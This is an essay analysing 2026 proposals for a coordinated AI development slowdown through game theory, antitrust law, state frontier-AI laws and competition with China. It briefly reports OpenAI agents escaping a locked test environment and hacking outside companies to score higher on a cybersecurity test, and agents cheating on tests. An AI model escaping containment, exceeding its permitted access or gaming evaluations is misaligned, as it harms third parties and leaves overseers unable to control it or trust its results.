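In 2026, the leading American AI companies began to discuss a joint slowdown in public, so the theory can now be compared with what real rivals did. In June, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to slow down to give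 society time to prepare.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), asks for support for an international effort to develop such tools. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

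### What the companies promised

The proposal that the other companies endorsed on 12 September came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
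2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, but it needs partners for the other two. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

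Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. None of these measures limits how fast a company develops AI.

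Anthropic went further in an announcement on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

| Step | What kind of step it was | Does it slow development? |
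|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement (July) | A request to the US government | No |
| Replies from Musk and Hassabis (September) | Statements of support | No |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (September) | Promises that did not depend on rivals | Not directly |
| Limits on the rate of progress (September) | A proposal that depends on other companies and governments | Yes, if they agree |
| White House Accord (September) | A voluntary promise by six companies | Not directly |
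| Anthropic's wait and training delay (November) | Voluntary steps by one company | Yes |

None of these steps is a full commitment in the game-theoretic sense, because each company can still change its mind. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the postponement may not have left it with less money for the race.

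Anthropic's announcement is harder to dismiss as talk because the company had by then sold shares to the public, and American securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about important facts. Anthropic could lawfully cancel the delay, but secretly training during it would be a legal risk.

The 14-day wait is probably a small sacrifice. Suppose a new model makes a company's research 30% faster. Each day of waiting then loses the company 0.3 days of work at the old speed, so a 14-day wait sets it back by about three days at the new speed. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would set a company back by two to three weeks on the same assumption. It makes sense for a company to accept a short wait alone and ask for a longer one that also binds its rivals. The six-week training delay is a larger sacrifice, unless Anthropic would have needed some of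 that time anyway.

### Clauses about careless rivals

Companies had already described in their safety frameworks how they might respond if a rival was less careful. These frameworks set out the safeguards a company will apply as its models become more dangerous.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, then announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, which also applied if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic would then have acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced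 this policy with one that separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The 2025 clauses are conditional strategies. They rest on an idea that also appears in RAND's model, where a country adds no danger by accelerating after its rival has. If the danger exists anyway, a company's expensive safeguards don't make the world much safer.

OpenAI's condition that it keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival helps prevent a downward spiral, but only among companies that accept the same condition. A less careful developer that doesn't accept it can still lower the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies with this condition keep their safeguards at 80 on a scale of 100. None of them may lower its safeguards first. Then a fourth company, without the condition, releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 20. If the other three judge that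 lowering their own safeguards would add little to the overall risk, each may drop to 21.

The clause is a weaker deterrent than tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that cuts its safeguards to gain speed may lose that advantage if others follow, but it faces no other penalty. The clauses also let a company reduce its safeguards if a rival did, but did not oblige it to slow down if its rivals slowed down. In a stag hunt, a promise to slow down matters more, because each player needs to know that others will answer restraint with restraint. Altman's decision to match Anthropic's promise on evaluators was a modest example of such a response.

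### A rule from another game

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. This could include an agreement between competing AI companies to improve their products more slowly, even if its purpose was to prevent a disaster.

Antitrust law may remove a joint agreement on pace from what Muthoo and Shepsle call the restricted game, but leave each company free to slow down by itself. This is a problem because the most reliable ways out of a prisoner's dilemma are agreements, such as deposits that each company makes only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium would be legally safer, since each firm only watches its rival and responds. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs can't base a conspiracy case on similar behaviour alone.

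But racing can be an equilibrium too, and rivals usually need to talk to move from one equilibrium to the other. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development and using what the companies had said as evidence. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm falls on people who pay for subscriptions.

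*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Altman may have meant only that OpenAI would work on safety alone, which requires no one's permission. Someone who believes there was an agreement could instead read his remark as a decision to go ahead with it without a waiver, so a statement that reassures a rival can also incriminate the speaker.

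Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver that would cover safety talks. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The difference matters because companies can discuss how to test a model without agreeing on when to build the next one.

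Antitrust lawyers see more room for cooperation than the companies' requests imply. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses, so its experts' opposition isn't simply hostility to industry.

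Guidance from regulators seems enough for companies to share test methods and accident reports, but it would offer less protection for an agreement on how fast to develop AI. Even if regulators promise not to sue, private plaintiffs still can, and American antitrust law lets them claim three times their losses.

A law that set the speed limit itself would avoid most of this difficulty. If Congress required every leading developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. They could also campaign for such a law together, because American courts generally protect joint appeals to the government. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes legislation of this kind its main proposal, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI improves AI.

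### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. The Trump administration described the request as digging a moat. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

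Economic theory gives the critics a reason for suspicion. When companies agree to compete less, they often earn more at their customers' expense. The leading company also has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this effect is strong enough, restraint has a higher payoff because it helps a company hire better staff. Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because it works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

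We can't determine Amodei's motives from the theory, but a pact can work even if its members have selfish reasons for keeping it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit and can still pace themselves. For everyone else, the design of the rule matters more than the motive behind it. A limit on how fast the most advanced model may improve lets weaker companies catch up, while a requirement that costs every developer the same amount favours large ones.

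The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a rule that would clearly not protect the leader. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Howard wrote that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He thought that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This is too strong, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rival would then have to stop too, so companies would overtake one another and the frontier would still advance. Howard was describing what someone who wanted to slow AI's improvement of AI should do, but he does not want to slow it himself.

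Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles a small part of Howard's rule, since the company briefly gives up using its best model for research. A critic could fairly ask whether Anthropic would accept a wait long enough for a rival to catch up.

Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, proposed a different test of sincerity. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture. That inference fails in a stag hunt, because a company that sincerely prefers mutual restraint may still refuse to slow down alone. A company's willingness to slow down alone would, however, be some evidence of sincerity.

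*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also objects to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt reliable reports of compliance could be enough. The evaluators would then have to tell rivals how fast each company's unreleased models are improving.

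### What the state laws change

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. In September, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws said that recent cases of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests were a warning shot (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

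California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

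These laws do not set how fast a company may develop AI, so both racing and pacing remain options in the restricted game. They affect the race mainly by making companies' promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. A safeguard the company promised voluntarily becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework.

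The company can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change. It does not even need to revise the framework if a clause already lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does, because lowering them under the clause's conditions follows the company's own rules. SB 53 therefore makes secret departures from a promise riskier than open ones. This helps in a stag hunt, where a company needs early warning that its rivals have changed course.

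Rivals learn less from the incident reports. Under SB 53, these go to a state office, which may keep them confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. The published frameworks describe planned safeguards but needn't reveal how capable a company's unreleased models are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information about those capabilities is what sustains pacing.

The fines are also small compared with what a company could gain from a breach. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If it expected to gain even $10 million from a breach, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught, though the damage to its reputation might. The revenue threshold does address one of the critics' worries, because New York's law exempts small companies trying to enter the market.

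These rules could change. A White House proposal would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted the proposal without imposing equivalent federal duties, companies would lose one of the few outside checks on whether their rivals keep their commitments.

### Players outside the pact

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave other developers free to continue. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow by more than that, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

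Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the American companies advance at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so the lead lasts 16 months. At three-quarters speed, it lasts 32 months. Either way, the slowdown has gained eight months by the time the lead runs out. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. American restraint alone can provide that only if the lead is at least that long.

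The limit would be looser if Chinese developers relied on American models and research, because an American slowdown would then slow them too, and tighter if they had more computing power than American companies assumed.

This is why the third step in Amodei's plan matters, although it is the hardest. He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The ranking fits the theory, because neither government gains much if its own companies' models help terrorists, so the first agreement needs little enforcement. A speed limit is harder to agree on because it restricts what the two sides are competing over.

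Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles. His argument holds if both sides slow down, because the gap between them stays about the same, but a country that slowed alone could lose much more of its advantage. Each side would therefore need to verify that the other had slowed, and automated research inside a data centre is harder to monitor than missiles.

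He also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while seeking cooperation. These aims conflict. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for pacing, but Salib expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. There has been some progress on smaller matters, and in his second essay Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

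Makers of open-weight models are a separate problem, whatever country they are in. They publish their trained models, so anyone can run them, change them or remove their safeguards. A company in a pact can withdraw an unsafe model from its own service, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A pact that slowed only the leading companies would also give open-weight developers time to catch up. In Polborn's model, where the most reckless player sets the danger, restraint by everyone else would then achieve little. Restraint would achieve more if the danger came mainly from the most capable models, because it would delay them.

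The US government is outside the companies' pact too, but it can change everyone's payoffs. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews in May because he feared it would endanger the American lead, and later signed a different version without a ceremony. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that in November he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". As long as the government refuses to limit the pace of AI development or grant an antitrust exemption, companies that want to slow down must do so individually.

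### Which models fit?

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin sees the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a need for assurance fits a stag hunt better, because in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting even when assured that the other will cooperate.

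The companies' statements are weak evidence that they are in a stag hunt, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would praise restraint too. A company might also praise restraint to avoid harsher laws. Berkowitz notes that members of Congress were demanding action at the time, less than two months before the midterm elections.

The companies' actions by November are more informative. For the most part, they made themselves easier to inspect, which required little sacrifice, and did not slow down in any way outsiders could measure. A strict prisoner's dilemma predicts this behavior, but not Anthropic's training delay, if the delay was a real sacrifice.

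In several models, the leader slows down first. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state with a strong lead may pause even if its rival races, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, the firm that is ahead waits. Anthropic's delay fits this pattern. It also fits Karpf's suspicion, since a company in the lead has a commercial reason to call for a slower race and would lose the least by setting an example.

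Alternatively, the delay may not have been a sacrifice. Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. If investors and customers reward caution, holding back may be a company's best choice regardless of what its rivals do, as in a harmony game. One morning's trading is too little evidence to establish this, especially as the announcement contained other news. And AI shares fell in September, when all the leading companies called for a slowdown.

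The events also can't show whether companies are in Tan's suicide region, where each expects to lose from the race but would lose more by staying out. Anthropic sold shares under a prospectus warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This looks like the behaviour Tan describes, but a company has to disclose serious risks even if it thinks they are unlikely. One episode with the same few companies can't show whether more rivals would make the race safer or more dangerous.

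In models of repeated play, the outcome depends on how rivals respond to a visible act of restraint. Anthropic's delay lasts until at least January 2027. If OpenAI and Google postpone comparable training runs, that would be the first sign of reciprocity in the speed of development. If they speed up to take advantage of the delay, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would both look more plausible as models of the competition. A rival that kept to its existing schedule would be harder to interpret, because it might have decided to race or might be waiting for evidence that Anthropic had really stopped.
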